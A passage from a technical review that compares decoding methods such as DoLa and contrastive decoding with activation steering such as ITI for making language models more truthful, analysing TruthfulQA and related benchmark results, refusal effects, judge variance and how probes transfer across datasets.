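| 13B | DoLa | 28.9 | 48.8 | 94.9 | 2.1 | 44.6 |
| 33B | Greedy | 31.7 | 62.5 | 69.0 | 38.1 | 31.7 |
| 33B | Contrastive | 33.0 | 81.5 | 45.0 | 62.7 | 36.7 |
| 33B | DoLa | 30.5 | 56.4 | 92.4 | 8.2 | 49.1 |
| 65B | Greedy | 30.8 | 50.2 | 84.5 | 19.1 | 34.8 |
| 65B | Contrastive | 29.3 | 75.0 | 57.9 | 44.6 | 43.4 |
| 65B | DoLa | 31.1 | 54.3 | 94.7 | 4.8 | 49.2 |

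With contrastive decoding against the 7B model, the 33B model refused 62.7% of the questions. Chuang and colleagues suspect the cause is a difference in how well the two models follow instructions. The test's prompt offers "I have no comment" as a reply. With greedy decoding, the 33B model gave that reply 38.1% of the time and the 7B model only 2.9%. If, for example, the larger model gives the refusal a probability of 0.4 and the smaller one 0.04, while a correct answer gets 0.4 and 0.2, the ratio is 10 for the refusal and 2 for the answer, so contrastive decoding favors the refusal. Results for the other sizes fit this explanation, since the larger models that refused more often on their own also refused more often with contrastive decoding.

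DoLa, by contrast, almost eliminated refusals. Chuang and colleagues do not explain why, but the late layers hardly change predictions for words copied from the question. The same may be true of a refusal phrase copied from the instructions. If so, DoLa would remove most of the support for that phrase, because on TruthfulQA it subtracts an upper layer's predictions.

DoLa's largest gain in True\*Info was 17.4 points, on the 33B model, where it gave fewer truthful answers than greedy decoding. But if the graders marked every refusal as truthful, the share of true answers among the questions the model attempted rose from about 39% to 53%. With contrastive decoding, that share was about 50%, but the model attempted far fewer questions, and they may have been easier.

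The True\*Info scores for contrastive decoding are also too high compared with the others. Each is the product of the truthful and informative averages in its row (0.815 × 0.450 = 0.367 for the 33B model). The greedy and DoLa scores are instead all within a point of the truthful percentage plus the informative percentage minus 100, as they would be if nearly every uninformative answer were truthful. By that formula, contrastive decoding would score about 35.5, 26.5 and 32.9 on the three models, three points above greedy decoding on the 13B model and below it on the other two.

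Contrastive decoding also did badly on reasoning, lowering scores on the GSM8K mathematics problems by 5 to 8 points at every size, while DoLa raised them by 1 to 3. Chuang and colleagues point out that the amateur, LLaMA-7B, can already reason to some extent, so subtracting its predictions removes some of the expert's ability. Using smaller amateurs helped, but contrastive decoding still scored below DoLa. The two methods were closer on FACTOR, where DoLa led in five of six comparisons, usually by less than two points.

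### ICD's comparison on Llama 2

Zhang, Cui and colleagues tested both families on Llama2-7B-Chat, with ICD subtracting a model they had fine-tuned to hallucinate:

| Decoding | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 37.6 | 54.6 | 28.1 |
| ITI | 37.0 | 54.7 | 27.8 |
| DoLa | 33.0 | 60.8 | 29.5 |
| ICD | 46.3 | 69.1 | 41.3 |

ICD is far ahead on all three measures, and ITI barely changes the scores. But Zhang, Cui and colleagues tested the edited Llama 2 that Li and colleagues had released, rather than fitting ITI to the model themselves. The result shows what a user of that released model would get, but not what ITI could achieve with its strength tuned for this test. ITI had also gained little on MC1 in its original test with 5% of the questions, where nearly all the improvement was in written answers.

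DoLa's MC1 fell by 4.6 points while its MC2 rose by 6.2. The two scores can move in opposite directions when probability shifts from the best true answer to another true one. In the Walt Disney example, suppose a method changes the true answers' probabilities from 0.45 and 0.15 to 0.30 and 0.35, and the false answers' from 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.32 and 0.03. MC2 rises from 0.60 to 0.65, but MC1 falls from 1 to 0 because a false answer now ranks above the best true one. On the same model and questions, DoLa beats ITI by six points on MC2 but loses by four on MC1.

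### Scores copied from other models

A table in *TruthX*, by Zhang, Yu and Feng, seems to offer a broader comparison, covering contrastive decoding, DoLa, ICD, ITI and TruthX, with Llama-2-7B-Chat as the baseline. DoLa scores 41.4 on True\*Info and ITI scores 32.4, which looks like a clear win for layer contrast.

However, DoLa's scores match the ones Chuang and colleagues reported for the original LLaMA-7B, and the contrastive decoding scores match theirs for LLaMA-13B. The ICD, ITI and TruthX scores come from the model named as the baseline, so the table compares DoLa and ITI on two different models. Zhang, Yu and Feng used the same released version of ITI as Zhang, Cui and colleagues, and its MC1 was 34.6, the same as without steering.

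*Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning* (2024) contains a similar mix-up that favors ITI. It labels ITI's scores for Llama-2-7B-Chat as LLaMA-7B scores. ITI did not improve MC1 on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but its score of 34.6 looks like an 11-point gain next to LLaMA-7B's baseline of 23.6. The mislabeling also puts ITI ahead of DoLa, which scored 32.0.

### Two tests that ran both methods

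Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Sharpness as Alerts*, compared DoLa and ITI on three Llama 2 chat models and tuned both by two-fold validation. Each cell gives greedy decoding, ITI and DoLa, in that order:

| Model | MC1 | Refusals | True\*Info |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 33.5 / 33.7 / 33.7 | 12.7 / 21.6 / 7.2 | 55.8 / 52.5 / 58.5 |
| 13B | 35.3 / 35.4 / 34.3 | 13.6 / 13.5 / 13.0 | 57.5 / 57.8 / 60.0 |
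| 70B | 37.3 / 37.3 / 36.2 | 30.0 / 30.0 / 23.0 | 47.1 / 47.1 / 54.3 |

DoLa leads on True\*Info at every size. On the 7B model, it leads because it makes the model answer more often. ITI's answers are truthful more often than DoLa's (66.5% against 61.1%), but ITI refuses three times as many questions. On the 70B model, ITI's scores are identical to those of greedy decoding on all seven TruthfulQA measures, possibly because the steering strength chosen during tuning was too low to change any answer.

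The paper's own method, Activation Decoding, scored slightly higher than DoLa, with 59.1, 62.3 and 55.7 on True\*Info. It applies the output head to an upper layer's vector at each word of the prompt to measure how strongly that word is associated with each possible next token. It then favors tokens strongly associated with a few words over tokens associated about equally with all of them.

Chen and colleagues also tested plain factual recall. DoLa scored higher than ITI in seven of nine comparisons on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several facts). DoLa gained at most 1.5 points over greedy decoding in exact matches with the reference answers, and up to 3.9 points on F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. ITI's two wins were both on the 7B model. In one of them, on TriviaQA, it matched 46.5% of the answers exactly, compared with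 45.2% for DoLa and 44.4% for greedy decoding.

Wang and colleagues ran both methods on six chat models as baselines for TruthFlow, using the same 409 held-out questions:

| Model | MC1: greedy / ITI / DoLa | True\*Info: greedy / ITI / DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 32.0 / 30.8 / 24.9 | 44.6 / 43.1 / 45.8 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 28.1 / 27.1 / 25.9 | 52.8 / 47.4 / 50.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32.8 / 35.5 / 25.2 | 48.0 / 49.3 / 50.9 |
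| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 47.4 / 46.7 / 36.2 | 74.4 / 71.1 / 72.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 47.4 / 43.5 / 37.4 | 70.0 / 64.3 / 71.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 35.2 / 36.4 / 30.6 | 58.3 / 61.5 / 61.2 |

DoLa has the higher True\*Info on five of the six models, and ITI has the higher MC1 on all six. Most True\*Info leads are under four points. With 409 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about five points, so each row is weak evidence on its own, except perhaps the one for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3.

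DoLa lowers MC1 on every model, by between 2 and 11 points. It also lowers MC2 on every model, which contradicts the ICD comparison. There are now three tests of DoLa on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and they disagree even about the direction of its effect:

| Test | Change in MC1 | Change in MC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Cui and colleagues | −4.6 | +6.2 |
| Chen and colleagues | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | −7.1 | −4.1 |

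The gap may come from how each group computed the scores. On LLaMA-7B, leaving out DoLa's final softmax raised MC2 by more than 11 points, so different scoring choices could easily produce gaps of this size. The groups may also have used different ranges of candidate layers.

### Which ranking holds

The best evidence on written answers comes from Chen et al. and Wang et al., because each group ran both methods on the same models. DoLa beat ITI on True\*Info in eight of their nine comparisons. Adding the ICD comparison makes ten for MC1, and ITI led in nine of those and tied in the other. These results reverse those in the LLaMA-7B table, where DoLa scored higher on MC1 and ITI scored higher on True\*Info.

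Neither lead is a strong reason to choose that method. ITI leads on MC1 mainly because DoLa lowers the score, while ITI usually changes it by a point or less. DoLa leads on True\*Info but scored below greedy decoding on two of Wang and colleagues' six models. The order may also differ on other kinds of questions. In the reasoning tests that Liu, Hou and colleagues used for USteer, ITI gained more than DoLa.

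The gains were also smaller on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Both methods added roughly 13 points to True\*Info on LLaMA-7B, but on Llama-2-7B-Chat DoLa added 1 to 3 points, and ITI's effect ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 0.5. Sun notes that the original tests used models with low starting accuracy, which left far more room for improvement.

The test setup affects the scores more than the choice between these two methods does. With greedy decoding alone, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 31.9 on True\*Info in Zhang, Yu and Feng's test, 44.6 in Wang and colleagues' and 55.8 in Chen and colleagues'. The groups used different prompts, graders and sets of questions, and did not all calculate the score the same way. Results from different papers therefore can't be compared directly, even for the same model.

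On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the strongest results come from ICD for contrastive decoding and TruthX for activation steering, but the two have not yet been compared fairly. Each result comes from the developers' own test. Wang and colleagues found much less benefit from TruthX than its developers reported, but they did not test ICD.

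## Do the gains hold on instruction-tuned models?

The best-known gains came from models that started with low scores. LLaMA-7B and Alpaca both scored roughly 30 on True\*Info without DoLa or ITI. Most people now use instruction-tuned models, which developers train further on example conversations and on human preferences between answers. This training already makes models more truthful, which leaves fewer errors to correct. Sun found that with greedy decoding, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave true and informative answers to 61% of TruthfulQA questions and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 76%.

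Sun's controlled study measures how much decoding methods still improve factuality. It covers 15 methods, five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters (one of them a base model), and questions from TruthfulQA, HaluEval and TriviaQA. But Sun did not run every method on every model, and reports DoLa, ITI and contrastive decoding only for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

### The comparison on Llama-3-8B-Instruct

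The main comparison uses 100 TruthfulQA questions. The last column gives the percentage of answers that were both true and informative:

| Method | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 66 | 69 | 59 |
| Sampling at temperature 0.3 | not given | not given | 61 |
| DoLa, best of seven layer settings | 65 | 67 | 58 |
| Contrastive decoding, contrast weight 0.5 | 93 | 61 | 57 |
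| ITI, steering strength 1 | 68 | 65 | 56 |
| TRACE-LD | 68 | 72 | 60 |
| Self-critique | 75 | 83 | 71 |

TRACE-LD is a small trained network that adjusts the logits and is unrelated to Ranade's TRACE. In self-critique, the model generates a critique of its first answer and then revises it.

DoLa, contrastive decoding and ITI all scored below greedy decoding, while sampling at a low temperature scored above it. But each point in these scores is a single question. On the full benchmark, TRACE-LD changed the verdict on about one question in five. If DoLa did the same, its true effect could range from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 8. A repeat of its 14-point gain on LLaMA-7B is therefore unlikely, but a modest improvement is still possible. The order of the three methods is very weak evidence of which works best.

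The implementations are another reason for doubt. Sun had to rewrite DoLa and ITI for Llama 3, and the new versions may not behave like the originals. Sun tried ITI steering strengths only up to 5, whereas Li and colleagues used 15 on LLaMA-7B. If both versions scale the vector in the same way, Sun never tested the original strength. Sun also doesn't name the amateur model used for contrastive decoding, although that choice can determine whether the method helps or hurts.

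Sun reports results on all 817 questions for only three alternatives to greedy decoding:

| Method | Change from greedy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.3 | +1.0 | −1.6 to +3.5 |
| TRACE-LD | −2.0 | −4.9 to +1.1 |
| Self-critique | +3.1 | +0.5 to +5.6 |

The paper's statement that no token-level method significantly improves the full benchmark therefore depends on TRACE-LD, not on DoLa or ITI. Sun calculates that even a test with 817 questions can reliably detect only effects of 4.8 points or more. By the same calculation, the minimum for a test with 100 questions is about 14 points.

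### Truthful because cautious

With contrastive decoding, 93% of answers were truthful, but the method scored below greedy decoding overall. A stronger contrast makes answers more truthful but less informative. As Sun raised the contrast weight from 0.1 to 2.0, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative fell from 66% to 40%. Sun concludes that the method makes the model more cautious rather than more accurate.

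That fits the results at high contrast weights, but the result at the lowest weight is harder to dismiss. At a weight of 0.1, contrastive decoding scored 66%, seven points above greedy decoding in the main comparison. If both tests used the same questions and grader, contrastive decoding at this weight did better than DoLa, ITI or a low temperature. The main comparison doesn't show this because it lists only the result for a weight of 0.5.

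### What the controls change

Sun applies six controls: training data from outside the test set, several judges, simple baselines, checks for answer length and refusals, confidence intervals, and repeated runs with different random seeds. Their effects are clearest for TRACE-LD:

| Test of TRACE-LD | Change from greedy |
|---|---|
| Training data overlaps TruthfulQA by 27% | +7.5 |
| Training data from HaluEval only | +1.0 |
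| Same judge model with a detailed scoring rubric | −3.0 |
| Different judge model (Qwen-235B) | −21.0 |
| Only answers of similar length | +0.5 |
| Only answers that are not refusals | −2.2 |
| All 817 questions | −2.0 |

Training on some of the test questions seems to account for most of the apparent gain. But the score fell by 1.5 points in a second experiment with the same 27% overlap, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Such overlap also can't explain DoLa's published gains, since DoLa involves no training.

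The choice of judge matters more for the other methods. The greedy answers scored 59% with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, 83% with the same judge and a rubric, and 70% with Qwen-235B. These scores are 11 to 24 points apart, and most of DoLa's gains in the tests on other tuned models below are 11 to 15 points, so changing the judge or its instructions can shift a score by a similar amount. The judges also disagreed about how the methods compared, which a fixed bias would not explain because it would cancel out in a comparison. Sun does not report how DoLa, ITI or contrastive decoding fared with the other judges.

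The length and refusal checks test whether a method makes answers more accurate or only changes their style. If a method scores higher only because it refuses less often, its advantage should disappear on questions that both versions of the model answer, as TRACE-LD's did. Changing the random seed moved scores by about 1.3 points, which is more than TRACE-LD gained under the stricter training rule. The simple baselines' gains call for the same caution, because the two-point lead of temperature 0.3 shrank to one point on the full benchmark and could easily be due to chance.

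### Reasoning before answering

Chain-of-thought prompting tells the model to reason before it answers. It changes neither the scores nor the activations directly, and in Sun's tests it usually did better than methods that do:

| Model | Benchmark | Greedy | TRACE-LD | Self-critique | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TruthfulQA | 61.1 | 59.1 | 64.1 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | HaluEval | 36.6 | 30.8 | 37.0 | 56.0 |
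| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TriviaQA | 75.6 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 81.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | TruthfulQA | 76.1 | 80.0 | 82.0 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | HaluEval | 39.0 | 38.5 | 69.5 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | TriviaQA | 62.8 | 62.0 | 63.7 | 78.8 |

Longer answers do not explain the improvement. When told to think briefly and answer in one or two sentences, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 75% on TruthfulQA, with answers less than half as long as those from greedy decoding. When it answered first and explained afterwards, it scored 59.5%, slightly below greedy decoding, so the reasoning seems to help only when it can influence the answer.

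The TruthfulQA gain for Llama-3-8B-Instruct is less certain than it looks, because the 73.0 matches the score from a test on only 200 questions. On those 200, self-critique gained 12.5 points, or 25 answers. On all 817, it improved 68 answers and made 43 worse, also a net gain of 25. If the 200 questions were among the 817 and the answers were the same, self-critique had no net gain on the other 617. The gain from chain of thought could shrink in the same way on the full set. Chain of thought's gains on HaluEval and TriviaQA are better evidence that it helps.

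Asking a model to check itself can also do harm. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct reconsider its answers to 4,422 factual questions in a second turn. It kept 81.4% of the answers that had been correct. Llama-3.1-8B kept 1.9%, which is so low that the prompt or the automatic matching of answers may be responsible. Sun saw a similar failure with a prompt that asked only for verification. The model replied with yes or no instead of an answer, and the score fell to 8%.

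### DoLa on other tuned models

Other papers report much larger gains for DoLa than Sun found, as well as some losses. Separating truthfulness from informativeness explains a good deal of the variation. Each cell gives greedy decoding and then DoLa:

| Model | Test | Truthful | Informative | True\*Info |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | ActLCD | 64.3 / 59.2 | 87.3 / 81.8 | 56.1 / 48.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | ActLCD | 54.1 / 61.4 | 51.9 / 68.1 | 28.1 / 41.8 |
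| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | ActLCD | 58.4 / 66.2 | 64.9 / 78.2 | 37.9 / 51.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | PruneCD | 78.2 / 78.1 | 76.5 / 91.1 | 59.8 / 71.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | PruneCD | 88.9 / 79.1 | 42.0 / 66.5 | 37.3 / 52.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | PruneCD | 73.4 / 57.3 | 51.3 / 89.2 | 37.6 / 51.2 |

In most of these tests, DoLa mainly made the model answer more often. In *PruneCD*, both Llama models became less truthful but so much more informative that the combined score rose by about 14 or 15 points. The prompt there instructed the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain, and the greedy answers were often uninformative. GLM-4-9B-Chat was already informative 87% of the time, and DoLa made it worse on both measures. Sun's result doesn't fit this pattern, since the greedy answers could have been more informative but DoLa didn't improve them in that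 respect.

In the tests by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, Gemma and Mistral became both more truthful and more informative, so fewer refusals can't fully explain the gains. Yet the gain was largest where the baseline was lowest, and the two tests of the same Mistral model differ by 22 points in its score with greedy decoding. Wang and colleagues, who measured that score at 70.0, found that DoLa added only one point.

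He and colleagues report that Mistral-7B's score fell from 53.8 to 42.9, but they used the base version, so this is little evidence about tuned models. The layer contrast is also not clearly the cause, because applying only the plausibility threshold and the repetition penalty lowered the score even further, to 40.9. The contrast more clearly hurt Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 44.1% on TriviaQA with the threshold and penalty alone but 33.6% when contrasting with the upper layers was added.

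DoLa can still make small models perform worse. Zheng and Li (2026), in *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models*, tested it on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. Qwen3-1.7B solved 40% of them with greedy decoding, but only 21% with DoLa and 28% with DoLa plus a repetition penalty. The larger Qwen3-8B went from 63% to 66%, a difference well within the margin of error. HumanEval doesn't test factual recall, but users who turn on DoLa for factual questions may leave it on when they ask for code.

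### ITI on other tuned models

ITI's gains also shrink on tuned models, and there is less evidence of large ones. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) reports that ITI raised the truthfulness of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 56.4% to 57.6% and its informativeness from 25.6% to 27.8%, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. Zhang, Yu and Feng had rated the same model's unsteered answers 86.3% informative, so here too the test setup affects the scores far more than the method does.

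Steering can substantially lower scores on multiple-choice questions. According to *REAL* (2025), ITI lowered MC1 from 38.6 to 36.7 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although MC2 rose by 1.5 points. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MC1 fell from 40.2 to 24.5 and MC2 from 60.2 to 40.5. The steep drop on Qwen suggests that the steering strength or the chosen heads did not suit the model, and anyone who applies ITI to a new model runs the same risk.

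### Confident errors

Instruction tuning may reduce errors, but it also seems to make the model more confident in those that remain. Huang and colleagues compared five base models with their tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions, counting wrong answers whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. The base models gave between 38 and 104 such answers, and the tuned models gave between 560 and 2,061.

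DoLa can hardly change these answers because its plausibility threshold removes every alternative once the top token's probability exceeds about 0.91. A five-token answer can still average 0.95 with one token at 0.77, so the contrast might make a difference in a few places. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DoLa reduced the number of confident errors from 324 to 297 (8.3%) and kept 97.1% of the correct answers. If the model originally answered about half of the 4,422 questions correctly, DoLa lost roughly 60 correct answers while removing 27 confident errors.

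Lowering the threshold would probably not help much. In more than a third of the confident errors that Huang and colleagues examined, the correct token was not even among the model's top 50. If the other tokens in an answer are equally certain, subtracting an earlier prediction can do little to change the answer. This may be one reason layer contrast gains less on tuned models, although the study's questions covered specific and often obscure facts, not popular misconceptions.

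### Gains from newer methods

Some newer methods have shown consistent gains on tuned models. ActLCD, which learns when to apply DoLa's contrast, raised the share of truthful answers by 4.7 to 13.5 points on all five general-purpose models that Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested. Informativeness also rose on four of them. This is better evidence than a higher True\*Info alone, which can rise even when truthfulness or informativeness falls. PruneCD, which subtracts the output of a copy of the model with some layers removed, raised Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3's truthfulness from 78.2% to 85.1% and its informativeness from 76.5% to 90.9%, but it lowered Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's truthfulness from 73.4% to 66.5%. TruthFlow's steering improved all six chat models it was tested on.

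None of these results has passed Sun's full set of controls. All three methods learn from labelled answers, and PruneCD and TruthFlow take theirs from TruthfulQA itself. The gains on plain recall are much smaller. PruneCD improved TriviaQA scores by 0.5 to 1.1 points across four tuned models, and a method that recovered many stored facts should raise trivia scores by more than that. The larger gains on TruthfulQA may come from resisting misconceptions, which is useful, or from changes in wording and refusals.

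### A parallel case in models that describe images

Research on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, shows how a method can improve a hallucination score without detecting hallucinations. A common benchmark, POPE, tests whether these models can tell if a given object is in a picture. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argued that contrastive decoding's gains on POPE came from the plausibility threshold and from pushing all the answers toward yes or all toward no.

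Bendre and colleagues then examined the activations of one of these models, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, as it answered 9,000 such questions. When it wrongly said that an object was present, subtracting the prediction for a noisy image pushed the answer further towards "yes" 96.5% of the time. A probe could tell from the middle layers whether the object was there, but it worked nearly as well when the model was given the noisy image. The subtraction therefore cancelled much of the information needed to correct the answer.

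They also replaced the subtraction with a constant that shifted the balance between "yes" and "no" by the same amount for every question. The best constant raised accuracy from 85.5% to 86.9%, more than any of the three contrastive methods did, even though it carried no information about the picture. They chose the constant on the same questions they tested it on, which inflates the gain a little, but the result still shows that a general shift towards one answer can produce gains of this size.

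The result was similar for captions. With ordinary sampling, 57.4% of the model's captions mentioned an object that was not in the picture. The noisy-image contrast left this almost unchanged at 57.2%, the threshold alone lowered it to 53.4%, and greedy decoding lowered it to 50.0%.

The threshold cannot explain DoLa's gains over greedy decoding in text models, but a general shift might. On TruthfulQA, the shift equivalent to favouring "yes" would be favouring an answer over "I have no comment". A researcher could test this by lowering the refusal phrase's score by a fixed amount on every question and comparing the result with DoLa's. If the fixed penalty did as well, DoLa's gain on that model would come from answering more often, not from factual knowledge added by contrasting layers.

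## Labels, tuning data and transfer between datasets

People who want more accurate answers about tax law or medicine rarely have thousands of answers labeled true or false. A method is more useful to them if it needs few labels and if settings learned from one set of questions still work on another. Decoding methods seem to have the advantage in both respects. Chuang and colleagues, for example, point out that DoLa does about as well as ITI on written TruthfulQA answers, although ITI requires supervised training with labels.

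### What counts as label-free

A label marks a particular statement as true or false, and can come from a person or a program. A method is strictly label-free if neither building it nor choosing its settings requires labels.

By this definition, DoLa is not label-free as Chuang and colleagues tested it. It requires no training, but they chose its bucket of candidate layers by the MC3 score on half of TruthfulQA, and computing MC3 requires knowing which answers are true. They used about 400 labelled questions for this, ten times as many as ITI needed to find its directions in its smallest test.

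However, ITI uses its labels to set far more values than DoLa does. DoLa uses them to choose one of two to four buckets, while ITI uses them to choose 48 heads and compute a direction of 128 numbers for each, a total of 6,144 numbers. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) grades methods by this kind of preparation. T0 methods use existing components as they are, T1 methods use examples to set something simple, such as a threshold, T2 methods fit an extra probe or controller, and T3 methods change the model's own weights. DoLa is T1 and ITI is T2.

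Most of the other methods also need data before anyone can use them:

| Method | Data needed | What the data determines |
|---|---|---|
| DoLa | Labelled validation questions | Range of candidate layers |
| SLED | About 5% of each dataset | Step size and other settings |
| DeLTa | Validation questions | Which layers to fit, and where to read the line |
| PruneCD | True and false TruthfulQA answers | Which layers to remove |
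| ActLCD | Reference answers, with errors marked by GPT-4o | When to apply the contrast |
| ICD | 10,000 false answers | The amateur's weights |
| DHI | 9,196 true sentences with the answers marked | The amateur's weights |
| ITI | True and false answers to about 40 questions or more | Heads, directions and strength |
| TruthFlow | A correct and an incorrect answer to each of 408 questions | The network that predicts each correction |

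ICD's training samples count as labelled, because ChatGPT wrote them to be false, but they do not have to come from the test set or share its format. When Zhang and colleagues moved on to biographies, they trained a new amateur on 3,500 false ones, so their result there does not show that one amateur works everywhere. DHI needs no false text, which Guo and colleagues present as an advantage over ICD, but it still needs true sentences.

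A few versions meet the strict definition. Subtracting the base version of Llama 2 from its chat version needs no data, only the two models, and it still raised MC1. DoLa also needs no validation if it searches all even-numbered layers instead of one bucket. When Chuang and colleagues tried this on TruthfulQA with the four LLaMA models, it kept 66% to 93% of DoLa's gain on MC3. In the SLED experiments, however, the same kind of full search made the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model score well below greedy decoding on FACTOR.

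### How few labels ITI needs

Li and colleagues used 81 labelled questions, a tenth of TruthfulQA, to set the number of heads and the steering strength. They also used labels to rank the heads and compute the directions, and they report that as few as 40 samples are enough for these two steps. Each question comes with about seven reference answers, so 40 questions provide nearly 300 labelled pairs.

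They also varied the share of questions used for training. As the share grew, the direction for the head with the most accurate probe soon became similar to the one found from the full set, and the model's truthfulness levelled off early. ITI's main results mostly agree with this, since using half of the questions instead of 5% improved MC1 but not True\*Info.

A small sample can give a useful estimate of each direction because the direction is only the difference between two averages. The random error in an average halves each time the sample quadruples, so most of the improvement comes from the first examples. Fine-tuning must use the same examples to adjust billions of weights. With 5% of the questions, it raised LLaMA-7B's True\*Info score only from 30.5 to 36.1, while ITI reached 43.5.

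### ITI on other datasets

A direction that is easy to find may still be specific to TruthfulQA. Li and colleagues stress that the benchmark covers only one aspect of truth, the avoidance of common misconceptions. To test whether ITI works more widely, they applied the TruthfulQA directions and settings to three other datasets without changing anything. The last column gives the score expected from guessing:

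| Test | LLaMA-7B | With ITI | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46.6 | 51.3 | 50 |
| TriviaQA | 89.6 | 91.1 | 50 |
| MMLU | 35.7 | 40.2 | 25 |

All three scores rose, so ITI did more than fit the answers to TruthfulQA. On the first two sets, though, Li and colleagues did not have the model write answers. They only checked whether it gave the true answer to each question a higher probability than the most plausible false answer GPT-4 could invent.

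On Natural Questions, the unmodified model scored below the 50% expected from random guessing, and ITI raised its score to about that level. LLaMA-7B may have assigned high probability to the wording of the false answers GPT-4 wrote, and ITI may have weakened that tendency without helping the model recall anything. The MMLU gain is easier to accept as an improvement because the scores with and without ITI are both well above chance. Li and colleagues suggest that this gain was larger than the one on TriviaQA because MMLU's questions and answers resemble TruthfulQA's.

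Writing an answer is harder than choosing one, because the model has to produce the right name itself. ITI's results on written TriviaQA answers range from a small gain to a large loss, though the steering directions used in those tests may not have come from TruthfulQA.

The answers that Li and colleagues publish suggest one reason TruthfulQA gains might not carry over to other datasets. On nine questions about matters of opinion, ITI changed five answers from false to true. In four of the new answers, the model says there is no single best or agreed choice, and the fifth is "I have no comment". For instance, when asked who is unambiguously the greatest basketball player of all time, the model answered Michael Jordan without ITI and "There is no single answer to this question" with it. That is the right response to a question with a false premise, but it doesn't help the model answer a factual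 question such as who won the 1986 Nobel Prize in Literature.

### DoLa with a borrowed bucket

DoLa has had a similar test, because Chuang and colleagues chose its bucket for StrategyQA's factual questions on GSM8K's math problems. The table shows the change from ordinary decoding in percentage points. The last column is for DoLa-static, with its single layer also chosen on GSM8K:

| Model | DoLa on GSM8K | DoLa on StrategyQA | Fixed layer on StrategyQA |
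|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | −0.3 | +4.0 | +2.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | +1.3 | +1.0 | +0.8 |
| LLaMA-33B | +1.7 | +2.2 | +0.3 |
| LLaMA-65B | +2.8 | +2.4 | +1.6 |

The bucket chosen on GSM8K helped about as much or more on StrategyQA. The fixed layer helped less on every model, which fits the idea that a more precise choice carries over less well. But on FACTOR, where Chuang and colleagues used Wikipedia passages to choose settings for the news passages and vice versa, the fixed layer usually did better than the bucket. A precise choice may carry over better to a new topic than to a new task.

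StrategyQA and GSM8K are also more alike than they look, since the model writes out its reasoning before answering in both. The best bucket often differs between TruthfulQA and FACTOR, however, so one chosen on either task may work badly on the other. The wrong bucket can lower scores substantially. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B scored about eight points lower with DoLa's upper bucket of layers than with its lower one. Even choosing the bucket on the right task does not guarantee a gain. Sakai and colleagues selected buckets by validation on FACTOR itself, and Gemma-2-2B still scored lower there with the contrastive methods than with ordinary decoding.

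### Where truthful directions stop working

ITI's transfer test used one old model. More recent studies test whether a probe trained on one kind of statement can distinguish true from false statements of another kind, which is easier to measure than the effect of steering.

Some probes transfer well between datasets. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks results from *The Geometry of Truth* against a classifier that uses only the wording of each statement. After training on comparisons of numbers, the wording classifier scored 49% on statements about the English meaning of Spanish words, no better than chance, while the published probes scored 97%. These probes must therefore rely on something other than shared phrases. Poulis and colleagues found similar transfer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where a probe trained at layer 25 on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements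 about which countries cities are in.

Changing the difficulty of the statements hurt transfer more than this change of subject did. When Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country, its AUROC was only 0.57 on the same kind of statement about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the activations contained a usable signal, but in a different direction. The model can check each fact separately when there are two cities, but has to keep count when the list is longer. Probes for one-step arithmetic also got much worse on problems with two or three steps. The harder statements are also longer, so length could explain part of the drop.

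Sentence form also affects how well probes separate true statements from false ones. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos to true and false statements, put the words in an unusual order, or translated them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered version, so a lower score means that the activations themselves separate true from false less clearly, not just that an old probe no longer fits. Scores fell on all the datasets, including TruthfulQA. They fell about as fast on MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. Negation, by contrast, hardly affected a probe trained on negated statements, which suggests that earlier failures on negation came from the choice of training examples.

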